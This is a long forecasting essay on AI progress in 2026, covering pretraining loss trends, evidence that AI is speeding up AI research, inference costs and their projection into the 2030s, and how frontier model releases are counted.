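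### The loss curves of late 2026

Pretraining loss measures base models more directly, because it doesn't depend on outside estimates of training compute. OpenAI measured the loss of its 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results, in which loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss.

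In oaoage's table, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, an improvement that would take 15 months at the older rate and two months at the newer one. The faster decline is surprising because each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before, so if compute grows steadily, loss should fall more slowly over time.

The size of the change is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text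 into tokens, and the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had five or six months before GPT-6.2, enough for a large training run of three or four months. On this account, it solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and used computing capacity it already had.

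If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, the two fitted lines give a rough estimate of the underlying pace. Loss fell by about 0.19 from late 2022 to November 2026, or nearly 0.05 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but a third of the recent one. In that case, the decline should slow towards 0.05 a year once the backlog is gone. If automated research caused the recent steepening, the faster decline should continue.

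Anthropic's curve offers some support for the catch-up account. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a series that starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. But Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. Anthropic's curve thus shows less of a break, without a long flat stretch like OpenAI's before it. The two companies used different test data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

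Kaplan argues that loss does not reflect much of what reinforcement learning adds, as the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 illustrate. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. A developer can also shift its loss by changing the training mixture or the format of the test.

The mismatch was reversed in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply without a matching break in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token, but benchmarks usually let it write thousands of tokens before answering, and models differ in how well they use them. A METR research note of 5 December suggests that OpenAI's progress may have come first from better use of these tokens and later from better base models. Overall capability could then have risen steadily even though neither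 component did. METR's staff present this as a hypothesis, and their notes get less review than their reports.

The ECI and similar measures are therefore a safer basis for cost forecasts than loss. A low loss makes a base model more valuable to train further, but no fixed formula converts loss into capability or revenue. An agreed cap on loss would complicate forecasts further, because unused algorithmic improvements could accumulate under it (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

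### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

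Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

That conclusion would require remarkably fast algorithmic progress. Effective compute has been growing 15× a year (5× from compute and 3× from algorithms). If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then for the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute must grow 15², or 225×, a year. If compute is still growing 5× a year, algorithms must now improve 45× a year. At METR's lower speedup of 1.4×, they would need to improve about 9× a year. The 9× figure is much easier to believe,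 although some of the gain on the index could come from training aimed at the kinds of task it contains.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

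The public data also fit other explanations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits it quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents weren't good enough then to explain the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly in late 2025, so this might be the same benefit from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

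Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes that mechanism plausible. Progress on three of its four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so its account overlaps with nostalgebraist's, but the two differ about the future. Gains from reinforcement learning should fade as it takes up a large share of the compute budget, while help from AI systems that do research should grow as the models improve. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Still, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the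 most important parts of model training on its own.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the unusually good result of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

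The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. But the October report rests on an index and counts of code changes, while Kavukcuoglu made his remark in an interview, so his remark is weaker evidence of a change of trend.

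AI assistance has probably begun to speed up research at some developers. For 2026, it seems better to assume that research across the industry is moving at a rate closer to 1.4 times its earlier pace than to twice, given Google DeepMind's steady index and METR's own result with all developers included.

### What a compute slowdown would do to algorithms

If compute grows much more slowly in the 2030s, better algorithms might make up the difference, or they might slow down as well. Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that they would slow down. It has two equations:

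Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which more experiments bring faster progress (λ) and each improvement makes the next one harder to find (β).

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run:

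growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Growth here means the rate of change of the logarithm. The researchers cite an estimate for OpenAI that λ ÷ β is about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

To check the first equation, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons lengthened with compute roughly as the equation predicts, though with signs of levelling off among the largest models. The researchers then applied OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models would reach 50 per cent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple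 trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the levelling off is real, week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Adding researchers, human or artificial, therefore doesn't change the result. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model can't count as evidence against one. They acknowledge this and restrict their forecast to the period before any such explosion begins.

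There is also some evidence against the proportional link. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, argues that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, rather than every seven as before, without faster growth in compute. It attributes this to companies finding that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability while using a small fraction of training compute. It predicts a return towards the older rate in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning has become expensive. If so, the model missed a one-off gain, but the proportional link might still hold in the long run.

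Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which research needs both compute and labour. They gave labour about two thirds of the weight and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. This result depends on how fast labour grows, which AI could change. The table applies both versions to the 2030s, when computing capacity might grow only 1.5× a year. The last row illustrates a case where AI makes the effective research workforce grow 5× a year.

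| What limits research | Growth of research labour | Annual gain in algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | No effect | 1.5× |
| Compute and human staff | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Compute and AI researchers | 5× | 3.2× |

AI researchers could keep algorithms improving at about their historical pace through a severe compute slowdown, provided extra labour can replace the missing experiments. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. They also expected the automation of research to speed progress up.

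For the 2030s, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves 1.5× to 3× a year is more defensible than extending today's 3× to 6×. If computing capacity grows 1.5× a year, effective compute would then grow 2.3× to 4.5× a year, compared with 15× to 30× on current trends. In a software intelligence explosion, algorithms would improve faster than 3× a year, and the rate would not stay constant. Otherwise, algorithmic progress would depend heavily on how much compute developers reserve for experiments rather than for final training runs and paying customers.

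## Forecasting what it costs to run frontier models

Whether inference is getting cheaper depends on how its cost is measured. In 2026 the price of a fixed level of capability was falling very fast, but the cost of running the best model on a demanding task was often rising, and so was total spending.

### What happens when a model answers

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models inference in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results for every token. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache at each step.

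The arithmetic depends mainly on the number of active parameters, meaning those that the model uses for any one token:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones, adds computation that grows with the length of the text.

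In decoding, the chips usually spend longer moving data than calculating. At each step they read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips reads 576 terabytes a second, so a step takes at least 0.87 milliseconds. That step can produce one token for each of many users, who in effect split the cost. By Epoch AI's formulas, a rack serving 870 users together produces about six times as many tokens a second as one serving 100. Beyond roughly 870 users, calculation speed becomes the limit, and adding more users only slows the service for everyone.

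Long contexts reduce the benefit of sharing because both the attention arithmetic and each user's cache grow. With 25,000 tokens of context instead of 8,000, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 130 users.

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second when prompts have 8,000 tokens and answers have 1,000. The rack is equivalent to about 182 H100s, so at $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, it costs $364 an hour. It produces 1.44 billion output tokens in that hour, at 25 cents per million. The other rows below scale that cost by Epoch AI's estimates of how many tokens all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce.

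| Prompt length | Output of all Blackwell chips | Illustrative cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | $0.25 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | $0.85 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | $10 |

The first two costs are probably too low, since they assume that every rack is full around the clock. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens. The last cost is probably too high for agents (models that carry out a task over many steps), because each step repeats most of the text from the previous one. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high. A provider can cache its work on the repeated text instead of processing it again, but the cache takes up scarce memory.

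### Why a task can cost more when tokens get cheaper

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses:

cost per task = tokens per task × cost per token

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 10 cents. Two years later the price has fallen tenfold to $1 per million, but the user now gives the whole job to an agent, which takes 50 turns of 10,000 tokens each. The job uses 500,000 tokens and costs 50 cents, five times as much as the chatbot's answer.

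Rereading makes the difference larger. If the agent rereads everything written so far at every turn, that adds about 12 million tokens over the 50 turns. Even if the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, rereading adds about $1.20 and more than triples the cost. The prices are invented, but 50 turns is realistic. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, gives a range of 20 to 100 per task.

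### The falling price of a fixed capability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by a factor of 13 a year on average, with a range of 16 to 19 for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents a question in under 18 months.

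How fast prices fall depends even more on the age of a capability than on the subject. Prices fall 75× a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of serving the model falls more slowly than the price.

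Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prices fall 5× to 10× a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, gives a fall of about 30× over the previous year. An older analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with the fastest all in the most recent year of its data. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the task chosen, an average over several benchmarks is a safer basis for a forecast than one striking example.

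Cheaper chips explain little of this fall. Their price-performance improves 1.49× a year, which accounts for about 16 per cent of a 13× fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest has to come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient serving, shorter answers and lower margins. Investors may also be subsidising prices by covering developers' losses, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected. Another reader pointed out that benchmark scores leave out the retries and human checking that real work needs. These probably get cheaper much more slowly.

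### The newest models

Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 show both trends. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about the same on the ECI as GPT-5 had the previous August. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher than Kimi K2.6, and its price per output token was 7.5 times as high. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as gross margin while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve.

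The best model's price per token doesn't always rise. GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper than GPT-4 at launch. The number of tokens per task has risen more consistently, because reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer and agents take many turns. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that an agentic reasoning model costs the provider at least five times as much per task as a basic chatbot. It predicts that inference costs per agentic workflow will increase more than fivefold through 2028. If that increase started in August 2026, it would average about 2× a year. Gartner published no method with the prediction, so it is weak evidence for the exact rate.

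### How much is worth spending on an agent

An agent's cost matters to a buyer only relative to what the money achieves. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human improve a result by the same amount. The agent is the better buy only for budgets below that.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents a record-holding program that trained the model in about 86 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated the agents' horizons at between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made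 real improvements, though small ones compared with what people had already contributed.

METR's breakdown of the agents' costs is useful for forecasting, although the human cost is very uncertain and one contest can't represent all research. Experiments took 70 to 90 per cent of the money in most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by at most about 30 per cent. METR thinks a better-designed setup would waste less on experiments.

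An expenditure horizon, the budget at which a developer would switch from agents back to human researchers, exists only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. If that changed, the developer could keep increasing its spending on agents until it ran out of chips or money.

### Demand and the capacity to serve it

Growth in raw computing power understates growth in capacity for running agents. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents, measured by this index, had grown 4.6× in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6×.

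Demand appears to be growing faster still. Epoch AI found that the tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, were growing about 10× a year. It expected capacity for a fixed model and context length to grow 3.4× a year. The time until demand catches up is:

years = log (capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log (demand growth ÷ capacity growth)

Suppose that at the end of 2025 the world wanted 1 billion output tokens a second from large models and could produce 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts. Demand would catch up with capacity 1.7 years later, in the second half of 2027. If capacity grew 4.6× a year, demand would catch up in spring 2028. With 128,000-token prompts, demand would already have been twice capacity at the end of 2025.

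The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small models. Some signs of a shortage had appeared by May 2026, when Anthropic was cutting quotas at peak hours and rewarding customers for off-peak use. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones, which improve quickly enough that those users don't have to give up capability.

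Supply could still overtake demand. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Together, these agents could work more hours than all US knowledge workers, and companies would need to find enough work for them.

### Serving and research on the same chips

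The table shows Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing capacity five developers used in December 2025, and what is known about how they divided it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Research and training against inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Roughly even in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About 60 to 40 in 2025, by spending |
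| Meta's frontier lab | 1.00 million | No estimate |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | No estimate |

Even the two known splits depend on which computing is counted. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on computing that OpenAI's total probably excludes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates this computing at up to about 25 per cent of OpenAI's own capacity. Including the full 25 per cent would raise the inference share from 50 to 60 per cent. However, OpenAI has received no revenue from Microsoft's use of its models since April 2026, so that use does not help pay for OpenAI's next model.

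Research also uses more and more inference. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month would multiply this use about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long, but it could soon make coding agents a major user of the company's chips.

In the short run, a developer has a fixed number of chips, and every one that serves customers is unavailable for experiments and training. Over a longer period, serving customers pays for research:

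gross profit per dollar of inference = gross margin ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At Anthropic's 2025 margin of 40 per cent, each dollar spent on inference left 67 cents for research, staff and everything else. At 50 per cent it would leave a dollar, and at 60 per cent $1.50. Using too many chips to serve customers delays a developer's next model, but using too few may leave it unable to pay for that model without new investors. Higher margins make this trade-off easier, but competition tends to push them down.

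### Why developers train smaller models for longer

Expected use also affects how a developer designs a model. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gets the best result from a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of serving. Over the model's whole life, using the approximate formulas for training and inference:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

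If every parameter is active, a 10^26 FLOP run under the Chinchilla rule produces a model with about 910 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Suppose a model half that size can match it after training on 2.5 times as much text. Training the smaller model takes 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter more, but serving each token takes 910 billion fewer FLOP. These savings offset the extra training compute after about 27 trillion tokens. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products in 2026, and at that rate would process 27 trillion in just over six hours.

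The saving has limits, because each further halving of the model's size requires disproportionately more text, and a small model may never match a large one on the hardest problems. But a developer that expects heavy use has a strong reason to spend more on training than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Reinforcement learning strengthens that reason, since the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts during training. A forecaster who uses the Chinchilla rule to infer a model's size from its training compute will therefore often overestimate the cost of serving the model.

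### Price at fixed capability in the 2030s

Extending the 13× trend for nine years would make today's capabilities 10 billion times cheaper, which is as implausible as the 40-cent training run. Chips alone might keep lowering prices 1.5× a year. Better algorithms should lower prices further, but by less than they reduce training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute rises with the square of model size, so cutting training compute to a third makes the model only 1.7 times smaller. If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.5× to 3× a year in the 2030s, as assumed above, chips and algorithms together would lower the cost of a token 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

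Competition, more efficient serving and longer training of small models should add to that, especially in the first years after a capability appears. A reasonable central assumption is 4× a year, with 2× and 13× as low and high cases. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $100 when a model can first do it, at the end of 2030.

| Fall per year | Price at the end of 2032 | Price at the end of 2035 |
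|---|---|---|
| 2× | $25 | $3 |
| 4× | $6 | 10 cents |
| 13× | 59 cents | 0.03 cents |

### Cost of a frontier task in the 2030s

The forecast for each year's best model depends mainly on how quickly tasks get longer compared with how quickly tokens get cheaper. Suppose a typical agent task costs $10 at the end of 2026. If Gartner is roughly right and the cost doubles each year, it reaches $40 at the end of 2028. If it then grew 1.5× a year, it would be about $680 at the end of 2035. It would still be $40 if it levelled off in 2028, and about $5,100 if it kept doubling.

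At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $680 buys four and a half hours of a skilled person's time and $5,100 buys 34 hours. The higher figures therefore make sense only if agents take on much longer jobs, or jobs that people can't do. For ordinary work, the price of human labour limits what agents can cost, and competition from cheaper models will often keep prices well below that limit.

### Total spending on inference in the 2030s

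Total spending on inference depends on how much customers use models, so neither of the other two projections determines it. A developer's compute budget is a better starting point. Under the central assumption in the section on money, a large developer would spend $330 billion to $640 billion on compute in 2030. If inference takes 60 to 75 per cent of that, it would cost $200 billion to $480 billion.

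The central estimate for inference spending in 2030 is $250 billion, two thirds of a $375 billion compute bill. This also fits the evidence on revenue. At a gross margin of 60 per cent, it would require revenue of $625 billion, which is within the range that Anthropic's share price seemed to imply for that year. If inference spending then grows 1.25× a year, it reaches about $760 billion in 2035. The low case starts at $200 billion and grows 1.1× a year, reaching $320 billion in 2035. The high case starts at $480 billion and grows 1.5× a year, reaching $3.6 trillion, about 3 per cent of current world output.

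Software development shows how much customers might spend. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. If the world's roughly 14 million developers who use AI daily all spent that much on 220 working days a year, the annual total would be about $930 billion. At a 60 per cent margin, providers' inference costs would be about $370 billion. Most developers use far less now, so reaching even the central case for 2035 would require several professions to adopt agents heavily or consumers to spend much more.

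In the central case, $125 billion would remain for research and training in 2030, five times OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending for 2026. That spending would grow about 1.5× a year, more slowly than the total compute bill, because inference would take a larger share. If inference took only half the bill, about $190 billion would remain for research and training, but the developer would have less inference capacity to earn the revenue that pays for them.

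## Counting new frontier models

The number of new models a $125 billion research budget would produce depends on what counts as a new model. In the first half of 2026, developers released one every 21, 8, 4 or 1.5 days, depending on whose count is used.

### Four published tallies

Investors and bloggers made most of these counts, and each used a different rule. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses the strictest rule, counting only major versions from five developers. It excludes "point releases" but still includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers and treats a family launched on one day as a single release.

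Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) covers public language models from ten developers. It is software-generated and carries a warning of possible errors, so its totals are rough. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) counted the major developers' models in the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, starting in November 2025.

| Tally | Average gap in 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
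|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | – | – | – | 21 days |
| Segreto | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| Keenable | 17.4 days | 6.6 days | 4.3 days | 3.9 days |
| Tunguz | – | – | – | 1.5 days |

Where a source gives a release rate, the 2026 column shows the equivalent gap between releases. SwiftAlerts counts 17 models from five developers in the year to June, Keenable lists 55 in the seven months to July, and Tunguz found about 20 a month.

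The tallies also show different trends. Segreto's gap nearly halved in 2026, but Tunguz found no change in the release rate since November 2025. Keenable's figures are closer to Tunguz's finding, since 55 releases in seven months is an annual rate only about 12 per cent higher than the 84 releases of 2025. Both Segreto and Tunguz could be right if flagship releases became more frequent while the number of smaller models levelled off. Tunguz's period is too short to show that growth has ended.

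Counting only improvements gives much lower numbers. Tunguz found that the best score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index jumped by at least three points about every 3.5 months. At 20 releases a month, that is roughly one large jump per 70 releases. Keenable used another index and counted improvements of any size. It found that the average gap between record-setting models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

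A major release may count as a step forward on one index but not on another. OpenAI's president called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 61, the same as its predecessor and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a record 166 on the ECI, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164.

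### The pooling error

Suppose five developers each release a model every 60 days. Together they release one every 12 days. With ten such developers the gap is 6 days, although none of them has sped up. In general:

combined gap = 1 ÷ (1/gap of first developer + 1/gap of second developer + …)

A falling combined gap can therefore mean faster development, more companies in the count, or both. Segreto attributes the fall in his gap largely to new entrants, but the split seems more even in his own figures. His combined rate rose from about 13 releases a year in 2024 to 46 in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 7 to 23, which accounts for 16 of the 33 extra releases, so new entrants can explain at most the other half.

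The gaps for individual developers are more useful. The last column below converts SwiftAlerts' yearly rates into days.

| Developer | Segreto, 2024 | Segreto, 2025 | Segreto, 2026 to July | SwiftAlerts, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days | 61 days |
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days | 73 days |
| Google | – | – | Longer than in 2025 | 91 days |
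| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 183 days |
| Meta | – | – | No release | No release |

Segreto's rule counts about twice as many releases from Anthropic and OpenAI as SwiftAlerts does, but both tallies show the two companies releasing models faster. In SwiftAlerts's tally, Anthropic's rate has roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's has more than doubled. Neither result shows that AI is speeding up its own development, since, as SwiftAlerts notes, more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would also raise the rate. Segreto thinks the most recent halving of the time between releases came partly from developers no longer saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

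Meta had no models in the earlier counts, but by September its Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's coding index. A developer can drop out of the count for a year and then return, so the list of companies needs regular checking.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's count

OpenAI's releases are documented well enough to test these figures. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026) gives a dated timeline up to September, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* covers the autumn. The table follows the top model of each new version, starting with GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. It leaves out GPT-6.1 because that version had no model in Astra, OpenAI's highest tier.

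| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

The average gap is 57 days, with no sign of shortening. For the first four models it is 52 days. Segreto's average of 35 days would require six releases over the same period, so his list must include about two that Thompson's doesn't. Thompson's timeline has seven launch dates in 2025, also one every 52 days. Based on these dates, OpenAI didn't speed up in the first half of 2026. But the timeline is incomplete (it omits o3-mini, for example), so it can't rule out a modest change.

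Other rules give very different totals for the same year. OpenAI released at least 14 named text models between February and November, in about ten separate launches. The difference is partly due to a new naming system, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), in which the number identifies the generation and Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that "can advance on their own cadence". Segreto's rule would count the three GPT-5.6 models once because they came out on the same day, but it would count GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra separately because they came out 27 days apart. OpenAI could therefore raise its apparent release rate by spacing out the releases within each family.

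A model's release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and made it generally available on 9 July, so the gap after GPT-5.5 was either 64 or 77 days. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so it could count toward either year's total.

### New base models and updates

Most of these releases probably didn't need a new pretraining run. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a new base model in OpenAI's 2026 series. Thompson reports that OpenAI's president called it "a new base" and "a new pre-train" before its release. But a new base model isn't necessarily a better predictor than every earlier one. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5 has a similar pretraining loss to GPT-4.5, which came out fourteen months earlier.

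GPT-6 Astra very probably has a new base too. OpenAI told reporters that it came from the company's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. That run could have been reinforcement learning on an existing base, but this fits less well with the credit given to pretraining.

The evidence for the others is weaker. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's pretraining loss starting to improve with GPT-5.3, which suggests either a new base or further pretraining of an old one. Thompson lists two internal code names, Doug for GPT-6 and Bel for an expected later version. A separate code name may mean a separate base, but developers can also rename an update. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price, so it is probably a smaller model. It could have had its own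 pretraining run, learned from Astra's outputs, or both.

A reasonable estimate for OpenAI in 2026 is therefore two to four new base models: one that its president identified, a second that is very likely, and perhaps two more among the main versions. That compares with six top versions and at least 14 named models. The estimate excludes small models such as Luna, which may have their own bases.

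Anthropic's releases are harder to divide into new base models and updates. Between June and November it released Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, or about one a month. Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases have a new base model, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss and may well have shared one. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 could likewise be updates of Fable 5, and Opus 5 could be a smaller model that learned partly from a larger one, as Nesov suspects of some earlier Opus models.

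Two names can also refer to essentially one model. In OpenAI's comparison tables, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 score 80.3 and 80 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Fable 5 refuses most questions in one advanced biology test. These results would fit a single model sold with two sets of restrictions, though similar scores alone can't prove it.

A short burst of releases is a poor guide to a yearly rate. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At that pace Google would release about 30 models a year, compared with SwiftAlerts' rate of four major versions. Seven weeks is too short to pretrain four large models one after another, so Google either pretrained several in parallel or built some on a shared base.

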